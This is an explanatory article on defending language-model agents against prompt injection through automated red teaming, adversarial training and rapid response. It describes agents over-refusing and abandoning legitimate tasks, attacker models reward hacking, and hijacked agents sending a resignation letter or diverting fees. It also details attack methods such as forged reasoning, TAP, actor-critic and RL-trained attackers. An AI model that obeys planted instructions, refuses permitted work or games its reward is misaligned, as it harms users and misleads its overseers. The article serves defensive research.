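# Automated red teaming, adversarial training and rapid response in AI security

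## What prompt injection is, and the three practices used against it

Prompt injection is an attack on software built on a large language model (LLM), the type of AI system behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The attacker supplies text or images that make the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's or developer's. The problem is most serious for agents, which are models that take actions on a user's behalf, such as opening web pages, reading email, running code and pressing buttons. An attacker who can direct an agent can do those things too.

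AI companies defend agents with three practices, and use the results of each in the others. In automated red teaming, software (usually another language model) searches for inputs that make the target model fail. In adversarial training, developers train the model on attacks so that it learns to resist them and still do its task. In a rapid response loop, companies reproduce a newly found attack, apply an interim fix, then make a lasting fix and retest. They need a loop, rather than the single repair that most software flaws get, because of how a language model takes in text.

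### One stream of text

A language model writes by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens that came before. Everything the model needs for a job has to be in that one sequence. An agent's sequence starts with a system message, in which the developer sets out the agent's rules and tools. The user's request comes next, followed by the model's own output and then tool results, such as search results or the body of an email. Special markers show where each part begins and what kind of text it is. But the markers are also tokens, and nothing in the model's architecture forces it to obey the text after one marker and use the text after another only as information.

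*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older flaw. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into, say, the name field of a web form, and the database runs it. Web developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the contents of the field as a command. LLMs can't have an equivalent safeguard, because they process instructions and data in the same way. David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV asking for approval, and the model may act on it as if the recruiter had written it.

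David C calls such a system an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its privileges by someone who lacks them. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that they can only make this kind less likely to fail and less harmful when it does.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) investigated why the markers fail. They used probes, which are measurements of a model's internal activity, to identify which source the model attributes a passage to. The model attributed injected text to whichever trusted role it imitated, even when the markers labelled it differently. The researchers then wrote fake reasoning in the model's own style and placed it in user prompts and tool outputs, which raised success rates against leading models from near zero to 60%. The degree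 of confusion, measured before the model began its reply, predicted whether an attack would work. On this account, a command on a web page hijacks an agent because it sounds like something a user would write.

### The resignation letter

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives a now standard example. Atlas is a web browser launched in October 2025. In its agent mode, the model views pages, clicks and types in the user's browser, with access to any accounts the user has logged in to. In OpenAI's demonstration, an automated attacker planted in a user's inbox an email containing instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent came across the email, treated its instructions as authoritative, and sent the resignation instead of writing the reply.

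The attacker needed only the ability to send an email, not a password or a flaw in the browser's code. The user's request was harmless, and the user had good reasons for letting the agent send mail in their name. OpenAI notes that hostile text can also reach such an agent through attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums or any web page, and that a hijacked agent can do most of what a person can do in a browser, including sending money and deleting files.

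OpenAI ran that test on its own product. It is harder to say how often real attackers use prompt injection. In November 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) that it had "not yet seen significant adoption of this technique by attackers". Eleven months later, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails with hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI assistants as well as human readers. Criminals are now trying the technique, but the emails don't show that any assistant followed the instructions.

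### Who controls the input

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes up to three parties in an LLM product: the developer who builds the application, the person who uses it, and the outsiders whose content it reads. The simplest way to tell the main attacks apart is by which of them writes the hostile text.

In a direct prompt injection, the user types something into the conversation to override the higher-ranking instructions of the system or developer. For example, if a developer has set up a maths tutor that must not give away answers, a student who gets it to reveal them has carried out a direct injection, and the developer is the party harmed.

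In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider with no access to the conversation places hostile text in content the agent will read. The resignation email is an example. The victim of an indirect injection is usually the user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the person attacking a model was the person typing to it. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once an application fetches documents, a stranger can attack somebody else's session by planting text on a web page or sending it in an email. They showed that text on a web page, invisible to a human visitor, could steer the Bing chatbot in Microsoft Edge's sidebar.

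A jailbreak also comes from the user, but its target is different. The user wants help that the model's content rules forbid, for example with making a virus spread more easily, and dresses the request up as fiction or role-play to get it. Often no instruction elsewhere in the conversation conflicts with the request. The obstacle is the behaviour that the developer trained into the model. (The line blurs when a company also writes its content rules into the system message, since the same user message then breaks an explicit instruction as well.)

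Because of these differences, jailbreaks and indirect injections need different defences. Refusing is a complete defence against a jailbreak, because the person asking should not have the answer and nobody else is waiting for anything. In an indirect injection, a legitimate user is waiting for the agent to finish a task. If the Atlas agent had spotted the malicious email and stopped work, the user would have kept their job but still had no out-of-office reply. Worse, if an agent stops whenever it sees a suspicious email, anyone who can send one can shut it down. Greshake and colleagues already listed denial of service among the threats.

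The model should therefore ignore the planted instruction and finish the job. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues made it a rule that the model should ignore a conflicting lower-ranking instruction where it can, and refuse only where there is no other way to proceed. OpenAI now trains its models on the same principle. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes rewarding the defender, the model under attack, for both resisting the attack and completing its original task. Without the second condition, a developer can produce impressive security figures with a model that over-refuses, meaning that it declines or abandons legitimate work because the work looks suspicious. Over-refusal is the typical side effect of this kind of defence.

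### The hierarchy, the training method and the filter

The instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of instructions by how far the model should trust them. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the order as system, developer, user, tool. The model should follow a lower-ranking instruction only where it does not conflict with a higher-ranking one. For example, a customer may ask a car dealer's chatbot to speak Spanish, but may not instruct it to sell a car for a dollar. Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer as though it had never seen the conflicting instruction. They treated every instruction in web pages and tool results as one to ignore, a rule that would have made the product useless if they had applied it to users. The model learns the hierarchy in training and no outside software enforces it, so text that imitates a trusted source can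 defeat it.

Reinforcement learning is the main method for teaching a model to resist prompt injection. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule rewards some attempts, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Anthropic places injections in simulated web content during training and rewards its Claude models for recognising them and declining to comply. Developers can also train an attacker this way, by rewarding it for attacks that work. The scoring rule is the method's weak point, because a model will learn any shortcut that earns the reward. OpenAI names over-refusal as the classic example.

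A classifier is a separate model that sorts inputs into categories, in this case probable injection or ordinary content. Anthropic runs classifiers over all untrusted material that enters Claude's context and adjusts Claude's behaviour when one flags a probable injection. Crude attacks are the easiest to catch. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering, the manipulation con artists use on people, and that filters like these usually miss fully developed ones. A plausible work email with a plausible request contains nothing obviously malicious, so detecting the attack is about as hard as detecting a lie, often without the context needed to recognise it.

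### How the cycle runs

None of these measures removes the flaw, as the companies acknowledge. OpenAI expects that prompt injection, like scams on the web, will probably never be fully solved. Companies therefore have to keep finding attacks and blocking them. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google does this for the Gemini assistant in Gmail, Docs and its other office software. The cycle can be summarized in five steps.

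1. Find an attack that works. It may come from an automated attacker, a human tester, an outside researcher or a published report.
2. Reproduce it. Google's security staff run each attack again, check whether they already know it, record its technique and its impact, and assign it to an owner.
3. Patch. Engineers ship an interim fix outside the model. Often this is a deterministic defence, a fixed rule that ordinary software enforces, such as blocking a link or requiring the user's confirmation.
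4. Retrain. Developers generate variants of the attack and train the model, and any classifiers around it, to resist the whole family.
5. Retest. Google simulates attacks on its applications with the new defence switched on and again with it switched off, and compares the results. It keeps some of the generated examples out of training for evaluation, since a model may do well on examples it has already met and badly on fresh ones.

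A patch for the resignation email might require the user to approve every outgoing message. That would stop the letter, but it would not stop an email from persuading the agent to delete files. Retraining might help against that attack.

Each practice does something the others don't. Red teaming finds attacks, which protects no one until somebody acts on the findings, but developers cannot train against an attack that nobody has found. OpenAI reports that its automated attacker came up with strategies that had not appeared in its human testing campaign or in outside reports.

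Adversarial training gives a model lasting resistance. OpenAI says it "burns in" robustness to the checkpoint, the saved version of the model, so protection no longer depends on a filter recognising a particular wording. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that forged-reasoning attacks, which are closely related to those Ye and colleagues built, succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had trained against an automated attacker.

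But a new model takes time to train, and users remain exposed in the meantime. Rapid response can protect them sooner. Gavish says that configuration fixes take effect faster than a model refresh, and OpenAI makes the same point about its automated monitors. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, observed that a provider running the service centrally can watch its entire user base for a new pattern, which should keep an attack from being useful for long. This still doesn't protect the first users the attack reaches. Quick fixes also tend to be narrow. David C warns against relying on lists of known bad phrases, because an attacker can always rephrase them.

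### Where the formula came from

OpenAI brought the three practices together in its Atlas post of 22 December 2025, which ends by describing one response loop "combining automated attack discovery with adversarial training and system-level safeguards". The next day, Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, quoted a statement by Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, that the company was investing in "automated red teaming, reinforcement learning, and rapid response loops". Stuckey named the training method, reinforcement learning, where the post named its purpose, adversarial training. The two terms are easy to confuse because OpenAI also uses reinforcement learning to train its attackers.

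The three practices predate the claim, made in December 2025, that they work as a loop in which each discovery sets off the next round of fixes. In 2024 Wallace and colleagues trained one model by reinforcement learning to write injections and another to ignore them. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (May 2025) describes fine-tuning Gemini on attacks that an automated red team had generated. A month later, Google listed red teaming, adversarial training and model hardening in its defence strategy. Stuckey's statement at the launch of Atlas in October, which Willison reproduced, mentioned red teaming, training and rapid response as separate items.

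Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, told Nolan that red teaming can catch obvious failures but does not "change the underlying dynamic", and that scepticism was reasonable until agents had clearer limits on what they may do and whose instructions they should follow. Wallace and colleagues reported that by July 2026 OpenAI had spent six months training progressively stronger attackers and using them to train each new production model, so it now finds many attacks and retrains against them before a model is released.

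## Deciding what the attacker may do and what counts as a successful attack

Training a model on attacks helps only if a real outsider could have sent them and they made the agent do something it shouldn't have done. Before searching for attacks, a red team therefore needs a threat model, which defines what the attacker controls, knows and is trying to do, and a test for whether an attack worked. An automated attacker trains on the results of that test, so it will exploit a flaw in the test as readily as a weakness in the model.

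### What the attacker controls, sees and can try

The team first chooses the surface, the place where hostile content enters. It might be an email, a web page or an advertisement on somebody else's page. For a coding agent, it might be a file in a repository or the output of a tool. For an agent that works from screenshots, it might be anything that appears on the screen, including text inside pictures.

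The team must then decide how much of that surface the attacker can control. A stranger who emails a user controls one message, but not the rest of the inbox or the software that displays it. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for pairing red teaming with adversarial training, and lets the attacker plant text in data that the agent retrieves. The attacker may not change the system message, the user's request, the agent's earlier actions, the model's weights or the environment in which the agent runs.

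Attackers differ just as much in what they can observe. A thief who plants a payment request may learn only whether the money arrived. One who opens an account with the same product can try the attack on their own copy of the agent and watch what it does. Developers can see more, including the agent's full reasoning and the probability the model assigned to each next token. Those probabilities can show an attack getting closer to working before it succeeds.

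A red team can assume that the attacker knows a lot about the system, but it must limit the attacker to changes that a real attacker could make. If an attacker uses token probabilities to find wording that works, the result is still an email that a stranger could have sent. But no stranger could carry out an attack that depends on rewriting the system message, so training against it wastes effort. He et al. accordingly assume that the attacker knows the model's architecture, its input format and the defence, and can query the agent repeatedly. The resulting success rate overstates what a less informed criminal would achieve.

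The number of attempts can change the result more than anything else. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) paid 127 people to attack versions of GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model. Against the original version, the testers made an average of about 33 attempts per task and succeeded on 36.2% of tasks but only 1.5% of attempts. Either figure could be reported as the attack success rate (ASR). In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on comparing ASRs that don't measure the same thing.

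### GPT-Red's rules

GPT-Red, the attacker model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections, may change a single tool response or a small set of files. If the defender's task involves searching the web, GPT-Red can replace one search result. If the task is to make slides, it can add or alter a few files that an outsider might have supplied, such as a downloaded market report. It may not change privileged files such as AGENTS.md, where users leave standing instructions for a coding agent.

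GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the original content of the place it will edit. It also gets a limited number of black-box queries, which let it try an attack on the defender and see the response, but not inspect the defender's weights. After a query, it sometimes sees the defender's whole run, and often the token probabilities too. Its goals depend on the task and the tools available, and include sending out simulated private data, running untrusted code and deleting a directory.

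OpenAI enforces these limits itself rather than relying on the attacker to respect them. Its software usually inserts the attack at a place fixed in advance, and may also limit its length or require it to match the format of a genuine tool response. Ordinary code and language models then check each attack, and an invalid one gets a reward of zero even if it would have hijacked the defender. For jailbreaks, OpenAI rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for, say, a translation, since the user would learn nothing materially new. It also rejects attacks that don't resemble a plausible conversation.

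Wallace and colleagues judged these checks highly effective, but they relied on a qualitative assessment, which is weaker evidence than a measured error rate. They also acknowledge that one of their main tests, in which GPT-Red attacks successive OpenAI models, overstates how often real attackers would succeed, because it leaves out the safeguards around a deployed model.

### Turning ordinary tasks into attack environments

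OpenAI builds varied attack scenarios from the tasks it already uses to train its models' abilities, because an attacker trained on a handful of invented scenarios would learn little about the range of work that agents do. In one example from GPT-Red, a user asks an agent for a short PDF agenda for a youth flag-football camp. When the agent searches the web, OpenAI's software interrupts the run and gives the attacker the search result to edit and a goal, in this case financial theft. The software checks the edited result, puts it in place of the original and lets the agent continue.

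GPT-Red wrote text that imitated the agent's reasoning and called for the agenda to include a line directing registration fees to a particular bank account. GPT-5.1 included the line, while GPT-5.6 detected the injection and ignored it.

This conversion saves work because the original task already has realistic tools and files and a way to judge whether the agent did the job. The red team has to add only a place for the attack, a goal for the attacker and a check for whether the attack achieved that goal. The supply of attack environments also grows as developers write harder tasks for their models. OpenAI has converted tasks in browsing, email and calendars, general tool use and coding.

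For image attacks, the attacker must submit only a finished image. The image might fill a banner advertisement or a block of comments whose position OpenAI has fixed beforehand. If it replaces a document that the user needs, it must preserve the facts and figures required for the task.

That condition matters for text as well, and public benchmarks have broken it. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced a widely used set of simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks with injections planted in the data. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), by Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, found that some of these injections overwrite content the agent needs, such as the items and amounts on a bill the user wants paid. No agent could then finish the task, however well it resisted the attack. After Bhagwatkar and colleagues moved those injections and corrected some overly strict checks on the user's task, the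 share of tasks that an undefended GPT-4o completed under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%.

### Two tests and three measures

An agent can add the thief's account number and still produce a usable football agenda, so the red team has to check separately whether the attack succeeded and whether the agent completed the user's task.

He and colleagues put this in symbols. Let τ′ (tau prime) stand for the complete record of one run under attack, and τ for a run with no attack. With their subscripts shortened, the two tests are:

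- Φₐ(τ′) = 1 if the agent carried out the attacker's task, and 0 if not.
- Φᵤ(τ′) = 1 if the agent completed the user's task, and 0 if not.

Averaging the tests over many runs gives three measures:

- Attack success rate (ASR) = the average of Φₐ(τ′) over attacked runs.
- Utility under attack = the average of Φᵤ(τ′) over the same attacked runs.
- Benign utility = the average of Φᵤ(τ) over runs with no attack.

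In a hypothetical test, two agents each face the same 100 tasks, all containing a prompt injection. Agent A abandons a task whenever anything looks suspicious, while Agent B tries to ignore the injection and carry on.

| Result of 100 attacked runs | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| User's task done, attacker's task not done | 4 | 85 |
| Both tasks done | 0 | 3 |
| Only the attacker's task done | 0 | 1 |
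| Neither task done | 96 | 11 |
| **ASR** | **0%** | **4%** |
| **Utility under attack** | **4%** | **88%** |

Agent A is nearly useless, even though its ASR is perfect. Its four successes are probably cases where it never opened the planted content. Its benign utility would also suffer, because ordinary email contains many requests that look like instructions.

Real defences can behave like Agent A. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested an injection detector on a benchmark of conversational tasks to which they had added data-stealing attacks. The detector cut the attack success rate from 56.1% to zero, but utility under attack fell from 47.4% to 5.7%, and benign utility fell from 51.7% to 6.9%.

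A defence can make an agent less useful under attack without lowering its benign utility. When He and colleagues put a classifier called PromptGuard around a small open model, benign utility was 63.9%, slightly better than with no defence. Under one type of attack, ASR was only 0.2%. Those two figures alone would make the defence look excellent, but utility under attack fell from 31.9% to 16.2%, because the defence discards the whole of any tool result it flags, including the part the user needs.

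Utility under attack can also mislead, because a single run can complete both the user's task and the attacker's. He and colleagues attacked a larger model hardened with the method from *SecOPD* (2026) and the same model hardened with their own method, PIPETTE. Over 40 tasks, the SecOPD version completed 37 of the users' tasks and 12 of the attackers', so at least nine runs did both, and between 25 and 28 completed only the user's task. The PIPETTE version completed 36 users' tasks and two attackers' tasks, so between 34 and 36 runs completed only the user's task. PIPETTE is clearly the better defence, despite its lower utility under attack.

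A team can avoid this arithmetic by also reporting the share of runs that pass the user's test and fail the attacker's, which is Φᵤ(τ′) × (1 − Φₐ(τ′)) averaged over runs. He et al. use that product as a reward when they train the defender. *AgentDojo* defines utility under attack in a similar way, counting a run as a success only if it has no adversarial side effects. Agent B would score 85% on that definition and 88% if side effects were ignored, so anyone comparing two published figures has to check which definition each one uses.

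The choice of tests also matters for the defender, because measuring only robustness can favor a model that is worse overall. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini partly on harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones, such as a request for a password that the developer has said is not confidential, and counted refusals of these requests as failures. When they left those tasks out, the model's average robustness score rose slightly, from 0.941 to 0.957, but its score for avoiding over-refusal fell from 0.950 to 0.831 and its helpfulness score fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

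### Attackers that win on a technicality

Attackers, like defenders, learn shortcuts to their reward, which researchers call reward hacking. Some of these shortcuts don't involve hijacking the agent.

A benchmark can inflate the attack success rate (ASR) by giving the attacker access that no outsider could have. Agent Security Bench, a public benchmark, forces attacker-controlled tools into the set that the agent is about to use, then counts a success when the agent calls one. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose its own tools, with the hostile ones still available, ASR fell from 73.6% to 9.3%, which means that most of the apparent vulnerability came from the benchmark's setup.

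An attacker can also win by making the task too hard. For example, a system message may require valid JSON, in which every opening bracket needs a matching closing one. One of OpenAI's attackers asked for an object nested at least 50 levels deep, which makes it easy for the defender to miss a bracket. The output then breaks the developer's rule, but only because the model mismatched the brackets, so training on this failure teaches it little about whose instructions to follow. Guo and colleagues therefore choose tasks that remain easy for any model that prioritizes instructions correctly, whatever the attacker writes.

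Ambiguous rules cause subtler problems. In another of OpenAI's environments, the system message banned emoji, symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the checking code counted as a breach. Wallace and colleagues report that their attacker models commonly exploited such edge cases. A defender trained on this example could learn to refuse people who write in Chinese.

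Guo and colleagues guard against bad graders in several ways. They write each grader as ordinary code, because a language model judge is easier to fool. The attacker can change only the lower-ranking message, so the right behaviour depends entirely on a rule fixed in advance. For every task, they generate some responses that should pass and some that should fail, and discard the task if its grader can't tell them apart. A person then reviews the remaining tasks. They exclude jailbreaks because, they argue, code can't grade them objectively.

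They also suspected that coded graders might be necessary when attacker and defender train against each other, since otherwise the two could drift away from the real goal. OpenAI has since used this kind of training for GPT-Red with both coded and model-based graders, including scoring guides for jailbreaks, so coded graders don't seem to be necessary in every case. But drift could be hard to spot from success rates alone, because the same graders produce those rates.

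### Errors in the labels

Even with an honest attacker and a clear rule for success, some runs will be mislabelled. These errors distort the result more as the defence improves, because false positives make up a larger share of the reported successes. Suppose a grader wrongly reports a hijack in 1% of safe runs and never misses a real one. If the true attack success rate (ASR) is 40%, the measured ASR will be 40.6%, a negligible difference. If the true ASR is 0.5%, the measured ASR will be about 1.5%, and two out of three reported successes will be false.

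When OpenAI reran a set of attacks written by human testers against GPT-5.6, the grader recorded one success. A person inspected it and found that the grader was wrong, so Wallace and colleagues reported 100% robustness. A team can check every apparent success by hand when there are only a few, but it should also check a sample of the apparent failures, because otherwise it will miss successful attacks that the grader marked as failures.

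Checks of whether a model completed the user's task can also be wrong. After SecOPD training, a model was marked wrong on 46 maths problems that it had answered correctly before. A manual audit found that 12 of the later answers were correct, but the scoring software had failed to extract them or had rejected their formatting. One *AgentDojo* task asks the agent to send somebody a summary, and the original check failed any agent that sent that person two messages instead of one. In Agent Security Bench, by contrast, a model could earn a perfect utility score by calling every available tool at every step.

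Most of these checks look for an exact match. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found that four of the five benchmarks it examined rely mainly on such binary tests, which can miss a hijack. For example, if an attacker tells an agent to transfer money and the agent sends it to a different account from the one the attacker specified, *AgentDojo*'s standard check records a failed attack. *Render Before Reading* (2026) therefore adds a relaxed measure that also counts attempts. The strict measure is better for estimating damage, but the relaxed one makes more sense for deciding what to train against, because an agent that attempts the attacker's task has already obeyed the attacker.

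The same paper reports trials in which Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, had an ASR of zero under its default system prompt. In the records, the agent had often put off financial actions because details were missing. To reduce this, the experimenters told the agent that it had enough information to act and should not ask for clarification.

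## Building and training an automated attacker

Once a red team has a threat model and a test for success, it needs a way to generate attacks. Prompting a language model to write them takes the least compute. Best-of-N sampling takes more, because the team tries many attacks on the target and keeps any that work. Iterative search takes more still, because it also analyses each result and uses it to write the next attack. Training an attacker by reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red, takes the most compute.

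Researchers have used language models to attack other language models since at least 2022, when Perez and colleagues published *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. In 2024, Beutel and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker, rewarding it for attacks that were both varied and effective, including indirect prompt injections. Wallace and colleagues group both papers with earlier work that either prompted the attacker or trained it on narrow goals in a few environments.

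### Prompting and best-of-N sampling

A red team prompts an attacker model by describing the user's task, where the hostile text will appear and what it should achieve, then asking the model to write the text. The results depend heavily on the model. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) prompted Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to attack six other models on AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 attack cases in shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks. With ten attacks per case, it never succeeded against five of the models and succeeded in 0.2% of cases against the sixth. In a different test, the first attempts by GPT-5.5, a far more capable OpenAI model, worked about as often as attacks by human testers.

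Some models refuse to write attacks at all. For several experiments, OpenAI used an internal "helpful-only" model, which complies with requests that a released model would turn down.

In best-of-N sampling, the team generates N separate attacks on the same task and tries them all. If each works with probability p, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, so an attacker that succeeds 2% of the time has a 64% chance of at least one success in 50 tries. But p varies from task to task, and where it is close to zero, extra tries hardly help, because failed attacks aren't used to improve later ones.

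Wallace and colleagues compared best-of-N with an attacker that saw the result of each attempt before writing the next. Both used the same untrained model and the same number of attempts, on tasks from Guo and colleagues' IH-Challenge. The attacker that saw its results broke more tasks, and its advantage was largest when both had many attempts.

### Searching for attacks

Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), first designed for jailbreaks, does this kind of revision with two extra language models. One rewrites an attack in several ways, and the other scores how close each version came to the goal. TAP then drops the low-scoring versions and rewrites the rest. He and colleagues ran it with three starting attacks, three rewrites of each survivor, at most eight survivors per round and five rounds, for a total of 250 attempts per task.

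They also ran a genetic search, which keeps a grid of different attacks and rewrites them over many generations. It doesn't discard weak branches early, so an unpromising attack can still lead to a good one. With eight attacks in each of 31 generations, it used almost the same number of attempts, 248 per task.

Google has built several automated searches for attacks to test Gemini. *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes the basic scenario. A user has mentioned a passport or social security number earlier in a conversation, and now asks the assistant to summarise the latest email. The attacker wrote that email to make the assistant send the number to an outside address. Since the attacker knows neither the number nor the rest of the conversation, the same email has to work in many conversations.

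*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains the actor-critic method. One model (the actor) proposes an injection, and the target returns the probability that it would carry out the attack. A second model (the critic) uses that probability to suggest an improvement, such as a less direct approach, and the actor tries again. A rise from 0.1% to 1% shows that the injection has improved, even though the attack will still nearly always fail.

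Beam search uses the same probability more crudely. It starts with a direct request for the private data, adds random tokens to the end, and keeps only those that raise the probability. The finished injection may look like nonsense to a person.

TAP needs only the target's output, so an attacker without access to probabilities can use it. In the jailbreak version, a judge model rates how harmful each reply is. Google had to replace that score because it didn't help when the assistant either sends the passport number or doesn't. Shi and colleagues instead measured edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the assistant's output into the exact command the attacker wants. An email that goes to the right address without the passport number is closer to that command than an ordinary summary is, so the search keeps working on the injection that produced the email.

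These searches did well against a version of Gemini 2.0 with no defences against injection. TAP found injections that worked in close to 100% of unseen test conversations in nearly all settings, and at least one of the three methods exceeded 70% in every setting. The searches also take a lot of compute, since each step tries an injection on 25 to 50 conversations, and each search produced fewer than 20 injections.

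Those injections are enough to show that a model is vulnerable, but too few to retrain it. Google therefore added a fourth method, which it calls linear generation. In this method, a model takes injections that have already worked and adapts them to new scenarios. This produces many thousands of injections in the same number of steps, and Google used it mainly to make training data for Gemini 2.5. The method still depends on the other searches for its starting examples.

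### Training an attacker by reinforcement learning

Tree and genetic search start from scratch on every task, but reinforcement learning changes the attacker itself, so what it learns from one task can help with the next. For this reason, He and colleagues consider reinforcement learning the practical way to produce thousands of training attacks, and they consider tree and genetic search better suited to testing a finished model.

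The simplest reward is the attacker's test from the previous section. An injection earns r = 1 if the agent carries out the attacker's task, and r = 0 if not. Many recent attackers learn from this reward through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. If μ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation, the advantage of attempt i is:

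Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Programmers add a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero.

Suppose an attacker writes eight injections for one task and two of them work. The average reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43 ≈ 1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.43 ≈ −0.58. Other results for a group of eight give:

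| Successes out of eight | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to discourage |

The formula reinforces a success most strongly when it is the only one, which helps the attacker build on a rare discovery. But it treats new and old ideas the same, so an attacker that has found one reliable trick can keep earning rewards with it.

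When all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing. This is a serious problem against strong models. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance that a group of K attempts contains both a success and a failure is 1 − (1 − s)ᴷ − sᴷ. For groups of eight, this chance is 90% when s is 25%, about 8% when s is 1%, and less than 1% when s is 0.1%.

Yin and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained Qwen3-4B to attack two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. They tried RL-Hammer and PISmith, two established methods designed to cope with rare successes, but neither produced an attacker that ever succeeded.

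Their solution was to train the attacker on a series of harder and harder targets. Before each stage, they froze the attacker and measured its success rate against the next target. If the rate was above zero, training could begin. The choice of intermediate targets mattered a great deal:

| Targets, in order of training | Share of cases broken within ten attempts on the last target |
|---|---|
| Luna | 0% |
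| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | 1.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | 87.5% |
| Terra | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano, Terra | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | 45.0% |

GPT-4o-mini was too easy a target to train against. The attacker learned to beat it, but Luna blocked nearly all the attacks learned that way. Terra is more robust than Luna, so an attacker that moved straight from GPT-5-nano to Terra had almost no successes to learn from.

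These figures are somewhat inflated because they include the GitHub cases on which the attacker trained. The last attacker in the table broke 31.7% of the shopping cases, which it had not seen in training. Against six models it had never trained against, it broke between 21.8% of cases (Gemini 3.6 Flash) and 95.4% (DeepSeek V4 Flash). The result for GPT-6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, was 47.3%. When Yin and colleagues trained the attacker further against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, its success rate against that model rose from 35.5% to 82.3%. A team can therefore adapt a trained attacker to the next model without building a new series of targets.

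### The simulator in OpenAI's Atlas work

To red-team its Atlas browser agent, OpenAI combined reinforcement learning with iterative revision. It trained an attacker that could also try out each attack and revise it before submitting it.

The attacker proposes an injection while it is still reasoning. A simulator then tests how the browser agent would respond to it and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker reads this record, revises the injection and runs the simulation again. It can repeat this several times before committing to a final attack.

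The full record shows why an attack failed. For example, the agent may never have noticed the hostile text, or it may have noticed it and dismissed it as suspicious. Those failures call for different changes, but a pass-or-fail result doesn't distinguish between them. OpenAI doesn't show the agent's full reasoning to outside users, so its own attacker has information that criminals lack. The company hopes this advantage will help it find attacks before criminals do.

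OpenAI gives several reasons for training its attacker with reinforcement learning. A serious attack on a browser agent may take many steps, and only the end result shows whether it worked. Reinforcement learning can handle such late, infrequent rewards. OpenAI can also start from its best language models, so the attacker improves whenever they do. It can also use more computing power to search more widely for attacks.

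According to OpenAI, most earlier automated red teaming found simple failures, such as getting an agent to produce a particular phrase or make one wrong tool call. The Atlas attacker could lead an agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps. One of the attacks it found was the resignation letter. OpenAI published no success rate, so readers can't tell how often the attacker managed such long attacks.

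### How GPT-Red trains

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, also tests its attacks before submitting them. It has a terminal and a tool that runs the defender. It writes an attack in a file, sends the file to the defender, and gets back the results, which can include comments from judge models. It can then edit the file without rewriting the whole attack.

The terminal also lets GPT-Red write programs to run its experiments. In one example from Wallace and colleagues, it wrote a script that tested five versions of an attack five times each. Four versions worked every time and the fifth worked once, so it submitted one of the reliable ones. In another example, it found a secret PIN with questions that repeatedly narrowed the range of possible numbers.

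OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, in which attacker and defender learn at the same time. Each round has seven steps:

1. OpenAI's software selects a conversation, a set of files and a defender.
2. It chooses where the attack will go and what it should achieve, and gives GPT-Red whatever information the threat model allows, such as the user's latest message.
3. GPT-Red develops an attack, trying out drafts on the defender, and submits a final version. The software discards the practice runs.
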